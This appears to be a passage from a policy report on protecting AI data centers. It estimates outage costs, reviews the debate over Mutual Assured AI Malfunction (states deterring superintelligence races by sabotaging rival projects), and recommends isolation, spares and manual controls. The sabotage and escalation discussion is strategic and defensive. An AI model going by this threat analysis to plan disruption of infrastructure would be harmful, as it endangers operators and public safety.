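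### Why lasting damage costs far more than a shutdown

Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators, the specialized processors that train and run AI models, and each earns an assumed $2 an hour. If they all stop, the owner loses 100,000 × $2 × 24, or $4.8 million a day. Over 100 days the loss is $480 million. The same arithmetic gives very different results for different kinds of failure:

| Hypothetical failure | Accelerators stopped | Duration | Lost revenue |
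|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm trips the main breakers | 100,000 | 4 hours | $0.8 million |
| A bad update stops the coolant pumps until staff restore the old firmware | 100,000 | 3 days | $14.4 million |
| A fire destroys one of four transformers, with no spare | 25,000 | 100 days | $120 million |
| A fire destroys the main switchgear | 100,000 | 100 days | $480 million |

The $2 hourly price may be too low. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more in May 2026 than several years earlier because demand had grown so quickly. At $3 an hour, every loss in the table would be 50% larger, but a 100-day outage would still cost 100 times as much as a one-day outage.

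An outage lasts until the replacement parts arrive. For a large transformer, that can now take up to five years, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America. An owner with $480 million of computing idle would look for a faster option, such as buying a used transformer, paying another customer for a place in the queue, or moving the accelerators to a different site. Crusoe, the company building OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has refurbished transformers from closed power plants to avoid waiting. These workarounds make 100 days a more reasonable assumption than five years, even for a serious loss.

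Remote sabotage is more likely to cause a short outage than a long one. Stopping a pump takes one command, while destroying a transformer or switchgear remotely would require getting past several layers of protection, and researchers have tested most such attacks only in laboratories. Still, a 1 percent chance of losing $480 million has the same expected cost as certainly losing one day's revenue. Owners should therefore spend much of their security budget on preventing rare physical damage, even if short outages are far more common.

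### The argument that threatened sabotage could keep the peace

A rival government would care more about delay than revenue. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of such delay could stop countries from racing to build AI far more capable than humans. They claimed that a country with sole control of such a system might dominate all others, including those with nuclear weapons, so its rivals would sabotage the project first, through covert action, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centers. If every government expects this, none gains much by racing. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

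Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that the nuclear comparison holds. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a government would not know when to act. It might not see a rival's progress at all, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argued that the original proposal had underestimated this difficulty. Sabotage might also fail, since the rival could rebuild the site or move the work elsewhere. An attack on American infrastructure could bring a devastating response. Wildeford and Delaney noted that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer to accept American dominance in AI rather than attack.

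Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that critics were judging MAIM by the wrong standard. MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, not on punishing an attack afterward, so it can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They proposed a recognizable trigger: the moment when a large fleet of AI systems begins designing its successors without human researchers. They also argued that sabotage is feasible because AI hardware depends on supply chains so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

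The reply on attribution is convincing, but the objection about escalation remains. A government considering sabotage has to guess how its rival would respond, and a wrong guess could start a war.

Chinese-made power and cooling equipment could give Beijing two advantages in this contest. The simpler one is the ability to withhold batteries, spare parts or materials. This dependence is visible to everyone, so the threat is believable without secret preparation. Withholding supplies would work slowly, though, because a finished data center keeps running until something breaks. It would do more to delay planned sites than to stop a project that is close to success.

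The other addition would be access that lets someone disable equipment from abroad. Using it would be faster than an embargo and less provocative than a missile strike, and might be hard to trace. A deterrent threat works only if the other side believes it, but if Beijing revealed which devices it could switch off, American owners would disconnect them. Secret access is therefore more useful for a surprise attack than for deterrence. To delay a project that takes months, an attack would also have to cause lasting damage or stop many sites at once.

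The deterrence argument implies that protecting data centers too well could be destabilizing. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* warned that if AI projects could resist hacking and sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise advised governments not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Harris and Harris, by contrast, wanted the United States to protect its own sites, disrupt rival projects, and make any attack traceable enough that it could credibly threaten retaliation.

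This disagreement matters most for extreme measures, such as secret or heavily fortified sites. It is a poor reason to leave a pump controller open to the internet, because criminals and countries with no interest in a stable balance could use the same opening. Making a data center able to survive a harmful firmware update would still leave it vulnerable to missile attack.

### Defenses at the site

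As with cranes and transformers, the cheapest protection is to keep the power and cooling controls on an isolated network and let manufacturers connect only during repairs. This is less convenient and may require more skilled staff on site. Isolation does not stop a hidden radio or a timer in the firmware, so owners also need to inspect deliveries and test updates.

Buying from several manufacturers limits how much of a data center a single bad update or embargo can stop, but only if each manufacturer's equipment serves a separate part of the site. If half of a site with 100,000 accelerators uses pumps and chillers from company A and the other half uses company B's, a failure of all of A's machines stops 50,000 accelerators. If instead A supplies every pump and B every chiller, a failure of either company's machines can stop the whole site, which is worse than relying on one supplier. Different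 brands may also contain the same chip, as most servers do with ASPEED's controllers. Harris and Harris therefore recommended requiring variety in firmware as well as in suppliers.

Spare parts are cheap compared with a long outage. The transformer that went to Sandia cost nearly $3 million. If prices have since risen sixfold, a similar one would cost about $18 million, which is less than the example site earns in four days. Electrical equipment makes up under a tenth of the cost of building a data center, so the obstacle to keeping spares is mostly the wait for delivery. Storing a spare also keeps another site from installing it. Owners in the same region could share a few transformers if they agreed on standard designs. Spare controllers are cheaper, and a site can store them with a tested copy of the firmware that no outside connection can change.

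The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) called for more data centers so that computing is available elsewhere when one site fails. This would also make sabotage less rewarding. In the short term, however, the extra sites would compete for the same scarce transformers and batteries, and new sites that copied an old design could share its weaknesses.

When staff can no longer trust the controls, their last resort is to run the equipment by hand. This requires switches and valves that work without the network, and written procedures for running pumps and chillers at the machines. Staff cannot take over in the few minutes before a hall overheats, so simple temperature and pressure switches that no software can override should first shut the servers down safely. The length of the outage then depends largely on whether staff have practiced restarting the cooling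 by hand.

Inspection alone will not make Chinese equipment safe against a determined state. Harris and Harris quoted a former intelligence official as saying that the only guaranteed defense is to control every step from mining the minerals to installing the finished part. No data center will meet that standard soon, and they accepted that builders have to balance security against speed. In the meantime, isolation, spare parts and manual controls can limit the damage from a faulty part, including one made in an American or allied factory.
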